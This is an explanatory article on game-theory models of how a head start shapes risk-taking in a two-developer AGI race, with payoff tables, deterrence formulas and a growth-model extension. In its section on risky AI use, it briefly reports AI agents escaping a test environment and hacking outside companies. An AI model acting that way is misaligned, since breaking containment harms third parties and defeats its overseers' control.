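# How a head start shapes risk-taking in a two-developer race to AGI

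## The race, the head start and the choice of risk

In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), each developer wants to build it first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the competitors, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Developers can move faster by accepting more danger, but a disaster from one company's system would also hurt its rivals and everyone else. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out how much danger each side will accept. In the simplest case, two developers race, a leader and a follower, and the central question is how the leader's head start changes the risk each takes.

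### The rules of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams, which is easiest to follow with two. The leader starts with more capability than the follower, and the difference is the head start, Δ. Each developer chooses a risk level r, between 0 and 1, once and without seeing the other's choice. A developer's score is its starting capability plus its risk level, and the developer with the higher score builds AGI first. That AGI causes a disaster for both developers with probability equal to the winner's r, and otherwise works safely. The loser's risk level doesn't add to this probability, because the loser's AGI is never built.

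Capability and risk share a scale, so the head start, Δ, can be read as a difference in risk. If Δ is 0.2, the follower can win only by running a risk more than 20 percentage points above the leader's. In reality, how much speed a team gains by taking a given risk depends on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this by varying the range from which the teams' capabilities are drawn. When the range is wide, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

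A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it builds AGI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival builds AGI safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the winner runs a risk r of disaster, its expected payoff is 1 − r and the loser's is (1 − r)(1 − e). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put enmity towards China near the top of this scale when he said in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", as Axios reported. Two American companies competing for customers would presumably feel less enmity.

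All of this assumes that developers can influence the odds of disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defends that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of catastrophe is not fixed, and that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

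### What risky AI use means in practice

"Risky AI use" is shorthand for anything that speeds a developer's progress but raises the chance of disaster. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) gives faster adoption, deregulation and direct investment in capabilities as examples.

In the models, a developer can progress faster by taking more risk. The plainest example is leaving out safeguards that slow research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives rough figures for the time and computing power such safeguards take. After some of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, OpenAI isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training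 by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that skipped these steps would have saved the time and the computing power.

A developer can also hand its research to AI systems that it does not fully understand. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company steers its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, which it has mainly counted on to check whether training has produced the behaviour it wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that by September agents did much of the troubleshooting for researchers, but a person still had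 to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Heavy use of AI becomes risky as developers remove human checks, and they save time with each check they remove.

The timing of release is a third example. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI prematurely.

Speed and safety conflict less consistently than the models assume. Pachocki points out that concrete advances in alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend, have tended to come with general progress in AI. Some work that makes a developer faster may therefore also make it safer. Such work falls outside the definition.

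### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given the other player's choice. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only its own choice, though both may dislike the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium without calculating it. One team cuts its safety a little, the other does the same in response, and they continue until further cuts no longer benefit them.

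A race in which each side has only two choices is enough to show this. Analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, have likewise reduced the AGI race to a choice of whether to accelerate. The table below applies the rules of Armstrong and colleagues to invented numbers. The head start is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. A careful developer runs a 10% risk of disaster (r = 0.1) and a reckless one runs a 40% risk (r = 0.4). Each cell shows the winner, then the leader's expected payoff, then the follower's.

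| | Follower careful | Follower reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader careful** | Leader wins: 0.90, 0.45 | Follower wins: 0.30, 0.60 |
| **Leader reckless** | Leader wins: 0.60, 0.30 | Leader wins: 0.60, 0.30 |

Suppose both developers start out careful. The leader wins, and the follower expects a payoff of 0.45. If the follower turns reckless, it scores 0.4 against the leader's 0.3, wins, and expects 0.60, so recklessness is its best response. The leader now expects 0.30 if it stays careful and 0.60 if it also turns reckless. Once both are reckless, neither can do better by changing its choice alone, which is true of no other combination of choices. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 40%, and both developers expect less than they did when both were careful.

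Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by being reckless whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. The leader in the table is in a slightly different position, because it prefers to be careful as long as the follower is careful and becomes reckless only in response to recklessness. Some company heads describe themselves similarly. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei each favoured a pause, provided that every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and find that both patterns can occur in their model. When the danger is small relative to the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the danger is large, it would stop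 if its rival stopped.

A longer head start of 0.4 changes the result in the table. A careful leader then beats even a reckless follower, so it has no reason to take more risk, and the chance of disaster stays at 10%. Lower enmity also helps, though less reliably. If enmity, e, is below one third, the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly, so it becomes an equilibrium for both developers to be careful. It remains an equilibrium for both to be reckless, because the follower cannot change the outcome once the leader is reckless.

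### Two intuitions about a head start

A common intuition is that a developer well ahead of its rival can use some of its lead for testing and safeguards and still finish first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project applies this idea to the United States and China in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants a pause and an international agreement, but if China will not agree, he would have the United States develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing". The length of its lead then limits how cautious it can be. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

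The other intuition is that being behind makes the follower reckless. A developer on course to lose has less to protect, and a gamble may be its only route to winning. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Currie gets a related theoretical result by letting the follower start out poorer than the leader. The poorer the follower is, the harder it races, because it values extra consumption more relative to survival.

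These claims are about different players, so evidence that people who are losing take gambles does not count against the idea that people who are winning ease off. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one equilibrium in which the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to let safety research advance. It is harder to say how the two tendencies together affect the chance of disaster, since only the winner's risk counts. Under the rules above, a desperate follower that loses does no direct harm, but it does harm if it overtakes the leader or if the leader takes more risk to stay in front.

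The follower intuition also conflates what a follower must do to win with whether it wants to win that way. To win, a follower must always take more risk than the leader, by more than Δ. Winning this way becomes less attractive as the head start grows, and a follower far enough behind may give up, an effect economists have long studied as discouragement.

### From patent races to the models of 2026

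Economists have studied patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Around 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz modelled firms that each choose once how much to invest in research. Harris and Vickers, among others, then let firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In those models, research does not create a danger that all the competitors share. Armstrong and colleagues made such a danger central to their 2013 model of a race, and found that a longer lead makes the winner safer.

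In 2026 several economists returned to the problem. Currie combines the 2013 race with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a society with no rival weighs the growth that AI brings against the risk of extinction. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms adjust their speed from moment to moment and can choose between racing at full speed and pacing, which means holding development to the rate at which safety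 advances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had just called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

### The kinds of evidence

Models of this sort can prove that a longer lead makes a leader safer under stated assumptions and help identify which assumption the result depends on, but they can't establish that real developers resemble the players. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that the 2013 race is static, so it doesn't address whether rivals can observe and respond to each other.

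Experiments test the assumptions about behaviour. In the game that Domingos and Han designed, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and the player who is further ahead at the end wins a prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports what happens when language models play by the same rules. An experimenter can hold everything else fixed and see how a player's position changes its choices, which nobody can do with real companies. But the stakes are small, and the danger from unsafe choices builds up only for the player who makes them. The game therefore leaves out the shared danger that distinguishes an AGI race from a patent race.

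Contests outside AI provide field data with real stakes and measurable leads. They are most useful for learning whether leaders play safe and trailing competitors gamble. They are less informative about shared disaster, because a competitor who takes a bad risk in an ordinary contest mostly harms itself.

The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence but also the thinnest, because there are few companies at the frontier and no one can observe what any of them would have done with a longer lead. Their statements are also somewhat unreliable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of having long said one thing in public while their lobbyists work for the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Actions that delay a company's work or cost it money, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to training,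 are better evidence of how much risk it is willing to take.

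## Theory with a known head start

The race is easiest to solve when both developers know exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader then always wins, and that the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e if the head start Δ is smaller than the enmity e, and zero otherwise. They state the result in terms of safety and say little about how the two sides arrive at it. The derivation is short if there are two developers and ties go to the leader, as in Currie's version of the rules.

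### How each developer responds to the other

Suppose the follower has chosen a risk level r₂. The leader wins with any risk of at least r₂ − Δ, and any risk above that only makes its own AGI more dangerous. The leader always prefers to win, because winning gives it its own AGI instead of its rival's, and its own is also safer, since the leader needs less risk than the follower to reach the same score. The leader's best response is therefore max(0, r₂ − Δ). It takes no risk if the follower's risk is at most Δ, and beyond that it adds one percentage point of risk for each one the follower adds.

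The follower has more to weigh. To overtake a leader that runs a risk r₁, it must run slightly more than r₁ + Δ, and it then expects a payoff of just under 1 − r₁ − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − r₁)(1 − e). Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves

e(1 − r₁) − Δ.

The term e(1 − r₁) is what the follower gains by owning the AGI, multiplied by the chance that an AGI as risky as the leader's turns out safe. The term Δ is the additional chance of disaster that the follower must accept to overtake the leader. The follower does better by overtaking when e(1 − r₁) is larger than Δ, or equivalently when r₁ is below 1 − Δ/e. Above that level, the follower prefers to lose and is indifferent among the risk levels at which it loses.

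### The deterring level

A leader that wants to stay in front must therefore run a risk of at least 1 − Δ/e, the deterring level. The more dangerous the leader's AGI already is, the less the follower gains by replacing it with an even more dangerous one, while the extra risk the follower must run to overtake stays fixed at Δ. At the deterring level, overtaking is no longer worth that extra risk.

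With an enmity of 0.6 and a head start of 0.2, the follower would overtake a leader that ran a 50% risk. It could do so by running a risk of just over 70%, for an expected payoff of almost 0.30, against 0.20 from losing. If the leader runs a 67% risk, the follower expects 0.133 whether it overtakes or loses, so it has no reason to overtake. The table gives the outcome for other head starts at the same enmity.

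| Head start (Δ) | Leader's risk, and so the chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.667 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 1 | 0.4 |

Both the leader and the follower do better as the head start grows. When the leader is far ahead, the follower loses to a safe AGI, which is worth more to it than losing to a dangerous one.

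The chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of the head start to enmity. At a head start of 0.2, it is 80% if enmity is 1 but 33% if enmity is 0.3. In the paper, the developers' capabilities are random, so the head start varies from race to race. If each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 48% for two developers with an enmity of 0.6. That figure assumes that each developer can see the other's capability, and the paper's results differ when capabilities are hidden.

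### Equilibria that the paper leaves out

If both developers choose at the same time, the game has other equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss them. The calculation below is new and uses their rules.

The follower loses in equilibrium, so its risk level doesn't affect its payoff, and it may as well pick a very high one. Suppose the head start is 0.2 and the follower takes a risk of 100%. The leader then needs a risk of 80% to win, and it takes that risk because letting the follower win would mean certain disaster. The follower can't do better, since it can't raise its risk above 100%. These choices are therefore an equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 67%. In general, any leader's risk from 1 − Δ/e to 1 − Δ is an equilibrium if the follower's risk is higher by Δ. At a head start of 0.5, the range is 17% to 50%. Even at 0.6, where the paper's answer is zero,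 the leader could end up running a 40% risk. Currie calls the equilibrium of the growth model "clearly unique", but the same problem arises there because the loser's choice is again irrelevant.

The paper's answer is the safest equilibrium in each range, and there are decent reasons to expect the developers to end up there. One is the gradual process of safety cuts that Armstrong and colleagues imagine. If both developers start out safe, the follower takes slightly more than 20% risk to get in front, the leader adds just enough risk to retake the lead, and so on. The process stops when the leader reaches 67% risk, because the follower then no longer wants to overtake.

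The riskier equilibria also require the follower to choose a risk level at which it would win only when it would rather lose. For example, a follower that takes a 100% risk would win only if the leader took less than 80%, and its victory would then bring certain disaster, which is worse for it than losing. A sensible follower would avoid such choices. If both developers choose in whole percentage points, only one equilibrium then remains, in which the leader takes a 65% risk. With finer steps, the leader's risk approaches 67%.

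Another way to settle the matter is to let one developer move first. A leader that commits to its risk level before the follower chooses has no reason to exceed the deterring level, and with a short lead it may prefer less risk than that. At a head start of 0.1, deterring the follower requires an 83% risk and leaves the leader with an expected payoff of 0.17. If the leader instead commits to no risk, the follower overtakes it by taking a risk of just over 10%, and the leader's expected payoff from losing is 0.36. At an enmity of 0.6, a leader that moves first chooses to deter only if its head start is above about 0.19. A longer head start can therefore raise the chance of disaster, which jumps from about 19% just below that point to about 68% just above it. This requires that the leader be unable to change its mind, because once the follower has settled on 10%, the leader could win by taking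 a tiny risk.

If the follower has to commit first, the winner takes no dangerous risk. The leader can match anything the follower does, so the follower gains nothing by taking more risk than Δ, and the leader takes none. The chance of disaster for the same two developers with the same head start can thus be 0%, 67% or 80%, depending on who moves first and which equilibrium they settle into.

### What enmity means and how large it is

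A company with no ill will towards its rival can still have high enmity in this sense if losing the race would leave it with almost nothing.

In this model, a developer's enmity is the largest risk of disaster it would accept to win rather than lose to a perfectly safe rival. Losing to that rival gives it an expected payoff of 1 − e, and winning by running a risk r gives it 1 − r, so it prefers to win whenever r is less than e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. On this measure, such officials have an enmity of at least 0.1. That range is wide enough to include both races that a small head start would make safe, at an enmity of 0.1, and races that almost no head start would make safe, at 0.9.

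People who have thought about this trade-off disagree sharply. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity, which puts his enmity close to 0. The paper itself models states as caring above all about their own survival. For such a state, being at the mercy of a rival is as bad as extinction, so its enmity is 1.

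To illustrate this, they suppose that the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, if it builds one. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States rates these as equally bad, so it builds. The conclusion depends on that rating. The United States would hold back if it thought Chinese dominance only a quarter as bad as extinction and a Chinese system carried the same 10% risk of loss of control. The expected loss from holding back would then be 6.5% of the loss from extinction, compared with 10% from building.

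Currie argues for a loser's penalty of 0.2 to 0.3 because the losers of the Second World War received relatively light punishment, and by 1980 Japan's GDP per person was around 77% of that of the United States. This penalty measures lost output, so it isn't the same as enmity. The evidence is weak even for lost output, because Japan's income in 1980 reflected decades of its own growth as well as the treatment it received. Still, losing to a rival has sometimes turned out much better than the loser feared.

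Developers may also be able to lower enmity deliberately. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a clause under which each developer promises to donate a share of its profits to good causes if it wins. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, and so reduces the effective enmity. In the earlier example, enmity was 0.6 and the head start was 0.2. If each developer pledges half of the prize, and regards money going to the chosen causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster, their formula gives an effective enmity of one third, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 40%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.54 even after the donation, and the follower's from 0.13 to 0.36. With a pledge of about 71%, the leader would take no risk. Bova and colleagues find that whenever the race is not already safe, some clause benefits both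 sides, provided that they regard the donations as no more than half as bad as a disaster. The clause works only if the winner keeps its promise, however, and they acknowledge that a company with AGI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer affects what an agreement to slow down would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement needs enforcement, because each side is tempted to race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it, so the agreement only needs each side to be confident that the other will.

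*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two people who think an agreement would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms-control deal on superintelligence to be unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack without using them, but those who fear AGI see building it and "firing" it as the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate after its rival succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

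Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make a formal case that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma. Two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a fixed cost. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises its expected prize by 2.4. If the shared cost is below 2.4, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. If the cost is above 2.4, both keeping to the normal pace is an equilibrium, but so is both accelerating, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the full cost anyway. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium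 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger is large enough to rule out the dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both build it. If only one builds, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will refrain too. They conclude that monitoring of an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. The threshold is low because they value building alone at only 2, and someone who expected to control a superintelligence safely would choose a much higher number.

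*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the disagreement into a formula. If nobody builds, nothing changes. If only one side builds, it wins if it keeps control and suffers a disaster if it doesn't. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of disaster reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if a disaster is as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a side cannot lose if its rival refrains.

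The size of the danger matters in the same way in other models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players earn 2 each in a single round and two safe players earn 1 each, so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. The safe pair therefore does better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

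Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower the value of joint racing to 1 because of risks such as nuclear instability and misuse, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring dominance over rivals. This makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A player with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore still race.

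Many people are building AI very fast, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show that speed is in their own interest. Similarly, chess champions may play one another aggressively without being in a tournament.

Most of these models assume the two developers are equal. A head start affects each developer's incentive to accelerate differently. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, suppose the leader is 90% likely to be first at the normal pace and 97% likely if it alone accelerates. Accelerating is then worth 0.56 to the leader. If the follower can raise its chance from 10% to 40% by accelerating, doing so is worth 2.4 to the follower. At a shared cost of 1, only the follower has an incentive to accelerate.

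In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where luck plays no part, the leader has no reason to take risks as long as the follower is safe. If Δ is smaller than e, the follower would overtake a safe leader, so joint safety is not an equilibrium, even though both developers would prefer it to the outcome they get. To stay safe, the follower would need a penalty for racing or a share of the prize, while the leader would need only confidence that the follower will be safe. If Δ is at least as large as e, the follower has no wish to overtake a safe leader. Joint safety is then one of several equilibria, and the race resembles a trust dilemma. With no head start, each developer gains by taking slightly more risk than the other until both reach 100%, which is the closest the model comes to a prisoner's dilemma.

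This applies to a race that somebody is bound to win. For developers who can also agree to build nothing, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a side favoured to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause when the danger is low. Its assumptions are that losing is as bad as winning is good and, as before, that a disaster is nine times as bad as losing. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would then prefer the race whenever the chance of disaster is below about 8%, while two equal sides would prefer the pause at any level of danger. A developer that is well ahead therefore has less reason to race dangerously, but also less reason to stop.

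### Where the result depends on its assumptions

The formula 1 − Δ/e assumes that each extra point of risk adds the same amount of speed. But the first safeguards a developer drops might save the most time (diminishing returns), or small cuts might save almost nothing (increasing returns). The table below shows the lowest risk at which the leader can keep the follower from overtaking in each case, again with an enmity of 0.6. A developer's score is its capability plus the square root of its risk for diminishing returns, or plus the square of its risk for increasing returns.

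| Head start (Δ) | Constant returns to risk | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 47% | 81% |
| 0.35 | 42% | 23% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

A longer head start never makes the leader take more risk in any column, but the lead needed to make the race safe varies a good deal. With diminishing returns, the follower can gain a lot of speed from a little risk, so the last few percentage points of risk are hard to remove, and the leader needs a head start of about 0.77 before it can be completely safe. With increasing returns, the risk stays above 50% until the head start approaches 0.36 and then drops straight to zero. A leader that did not know which case it was in could easily misjudge how much of its lead it could safely give up.

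Taking more risks might not speed up a developer at all. Abraham and colleagues point out that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the developer down. A developer that expected this would have a selfish reason to be careful, whatever its position in the race.

The assumption of a single winner is more doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance may require a very large lead, and that the leader may struggle to get one while states can steal its models. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor adds that AI competition has no finish line, and that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new ideas. Both points suggest losing is less terrible than the model assumes, which would lower enmity and make the race safer. But theft and copying also shorten the head start. If they cut enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 and the head start from 0.2 to 0.1,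 the chance of disaster would remain 67%. They make the race safer only if they reduce enmity by a larger proportion than the head start.

A second AGI could also cause a disaster, but the model assumes it can't. If the loser's AGI added to the danger, a losing follower would prefer to be safe. The leader would then have no reason to take risks either. Once the leader was safe, though, the follower would again be tempted to overtake whenever Δ is below e. No pair of fixed choices would be stable, so the deterring level would no longer describe the race's outcome.

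Armstrong and colleagues also leave aside enmity above 1, where a developer would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a similar case, in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe because they see certain defeat as worse. If the model is extended to such a follower, it will overtake whenever it can, so the leader is secure only at a risk of 1 − Δ, where even a follower running a 100% risk cannot pass it. This was the most dangerous equilibrium in the ordinary case, and it depended on the follower taking a risk that it would regret if it won. A follower that prefers disaster to defeat would not regret it, so this becomes the only equilibrium. At a head start of 0.2, the chance of disaster is then 80% for any enmity above 1.

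## Theory when risky AI use also brings growth

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take risks only to win the race, so a developer without a rival would take none. But AI that is dangerous to develop may also make everyone richer, and then even a developer without a rival would accept some danger. Currie analyzes how a head start affects risk-taking in that case in a draft bachelor's thesis (Bonn, February 2026).

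### How much danger a planner would accept

Currie takes the trade-off between growth and danger from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones imagines a society that decides once how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. All the growth and danger arrive immediately, and survivors keep their higher consumption forever. Jones chose a growth rate five times the American average to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says he made up the 1% figure.

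In Currie's version, a developer chooses an amount of AI use, a. Consumption becomes exp(ga) times what it is today, and the chance of survival is exp(−σa), where g is the growth and σ the danger that each unit of AI use brings. Utility, the measure of how good an outcome is for people, equals ū + log c if they survive with consumption c, and zero if they die. The logarithm means that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, however rich they already are. The planner's optimum is the AI use that maximises expected utility,

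(ū + ga) · exp(−σa).

One more unit of AI use adds g to the utility of survivors. It also adds a danger of σ to everything they already have, at a cost of σ(ū + ga). The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives

a* = 1/σ − ū/g.

The quantity ū + ga is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because policymakers there value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With ū = 6, g = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the planner stops at a* = 40, when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. People then have a 67% chance of surviving, and survivors are 55 times as rich as people today.

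Few people would knowingly accept a one in three chance of extinction, and Jones shows that this result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1), the planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on with either coefficient. Growth from other sources also makes the gamble less attractive. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an extension of Jones's paper, assumes the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and in one of its cases the best period of AI use shrinks from 37 years to 15.

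### The race around the planner's optimum

Currie adds a race with almost the same rules as before, but AI use replaces risk in each developer's score and has no upper limit. If people survive, the loser gets the winner's consumption minus a share b, which is the loser's penalty.

As in the linear model, the leader always wants to win. If the follower chooses a₂, the leader needs AI use of at least a₂ − Δ to win. If the planner's optimum, a*, is enough, the leader chooses a*. Otherwise it chooses exactly a₂ − Δ, since going higher would take it further from the optimum. Its best response is therefore max(a*, a₂ − Δ).

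The follower, facing a leader that uses a₁, needs slightly more than a₁ + Δ to win. The additional AI use multiplies the chance of survival by exp(−σΔ). If the follower wins, it keeps all of its consumption, and if it loses, it gives up the share b, which lowers its utility by −ln(1 − b). In Currie's algebra, it does equally well either way when

ū + g·a₁ = −ln(1 − b) / (1 − exp(−σΔ)).

The follower overtakes when a₁ is below the level that solves this equation and prefers to lose when a₁ is above it. (The draft reverses this condition.) The leader chooses this deterring level unless the planner's optimum is higher.

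With a penalty of 0.3 and a head start of 1.8, the right-hand side is about 20. The leader has to use AI until a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption, which is twice the planner's stopping point and brings its AI use to about 140. The chance of survival falls to 25%. (The draft gives this as 0.25%, and the planner's 67% as 0.67%, but its formulas yield the larger figures.) Expected utility is 4.9, compared with 6.7 at the planner's optimum and 6 if nobody used AI, so both developers would be better off if the technology did not exist. More dangerous equilibria also exist, as in the linear model.

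The result is very sensitive to the penalty. At the same head start, survival is 52% with a penalty of 0.2, 25% with 0.3 and 4% with 0.5.

A head start of about 3.6 is enough for the leader to choose the planner's optimum and still win. Currie notes that the lead needed is roughly b/g, which would be 3 here, and suspects that there is an intuitive reason. The reason is that, at the planner's optimum, the harm from the danger of one more unit of AI use equals the value of the growth it brings, which is g. To overtake, the follower must bear the danger of Δ more units, a loss of about gΔ, to escape a penalty of about b. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when gΔ reaches b, which happens at a lead of b/g.

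### Deterrence through wealth

The danger of the leader's AI deters the follower in the linear model, but not by itself in the growth model. In the growth model, overtaking multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor whether the leader's AI is safe or dangerous (0.982 for a head start of 1.8), and the penalty matters only if people survive. A more dangerous leader therefore reduces the gain and the loss from overtaking in the same proportion.

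The follower is deterred from overtaking because AI use makes it rich. Losing 30% of its consumption lowers its utility by 0.36 units however rich it is, but the life it puts at risk becomes more valuable as consumption grows. At today's consumption, an additional 1.8% chance of death lowers its utility by only 0.11 units, so it would overtake the leader. When a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption, the same risk lowers its utility by 0.36 units, and it is willing to lose the race. Currie gives the example of someone who would accept a 3% higher risk of extinction to double a yearly consumption of $1,000, but would refuse the same gamble at $100,000.

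The leader thus deters its rival by making both of them extremely rich if they survive. At 140, the level that deters the rival, consumption is more than a million times today's. No one has evidence about how people that rich would trade off money against survival, so the particular figures deserve little weight.

### Whether catching up adds growth

The algebra above makes the important assumption that the follower's extra AI use adds danger but no growth. The follower must use Δ more AI than the leader to overtake it, and AI use is supposed to bring growth, yet a follower that wins gets only the growth that the leader's AI use would have brought.

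This makes sense if growth depends on the capability that the winner reaches. A follower that catches up has the same capability as the leader and so the same effect on the economy, and its catch-up effort only closes the initial gap. A footnote in the draft fits this interpretation, because it gives the leader and the follower the same growth whichever of them wins. But under Currie's rules, the winner's consumption is exp(ga) for its own a, which, taken literally, gives the follower growth from all of its AI use. Jones's original setting supports the literal version, since AI use there means years of running the AI, and each year adds to consumption.

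The calculation for the literal version is new. The follower's utility after winning rises by gΔ, and the condition for indifference becomes

ū + g·a₁ = [−ln(1 − b) + gΔ·exp(−σΔ)] / (1 − exp(−σΔ)).

The table compares the two versions at a penalty of 0.3.

| Head start (Δ) | Leader's AI use and survival if catching up adds no growth | Leader's AI use and survival if catching up adds growth |
|---|---|---|
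| 1 | 298, 5% | 398, 2% |
| 1.8 | 140, 25% | 239, 9% |
| 4 | 40, 67% | 129, 28% |
| 10 | 40, 67% | 73, 48% |
| 20 | 40, 67% | 50, 61% |
| 30 | 40, 67% | 40, 67% |

A longer head start makes the race safer in both columns, but the lead needed to restore the planner's optimum rises from 3.6 to about 29 years of AI use, in Jones's units.

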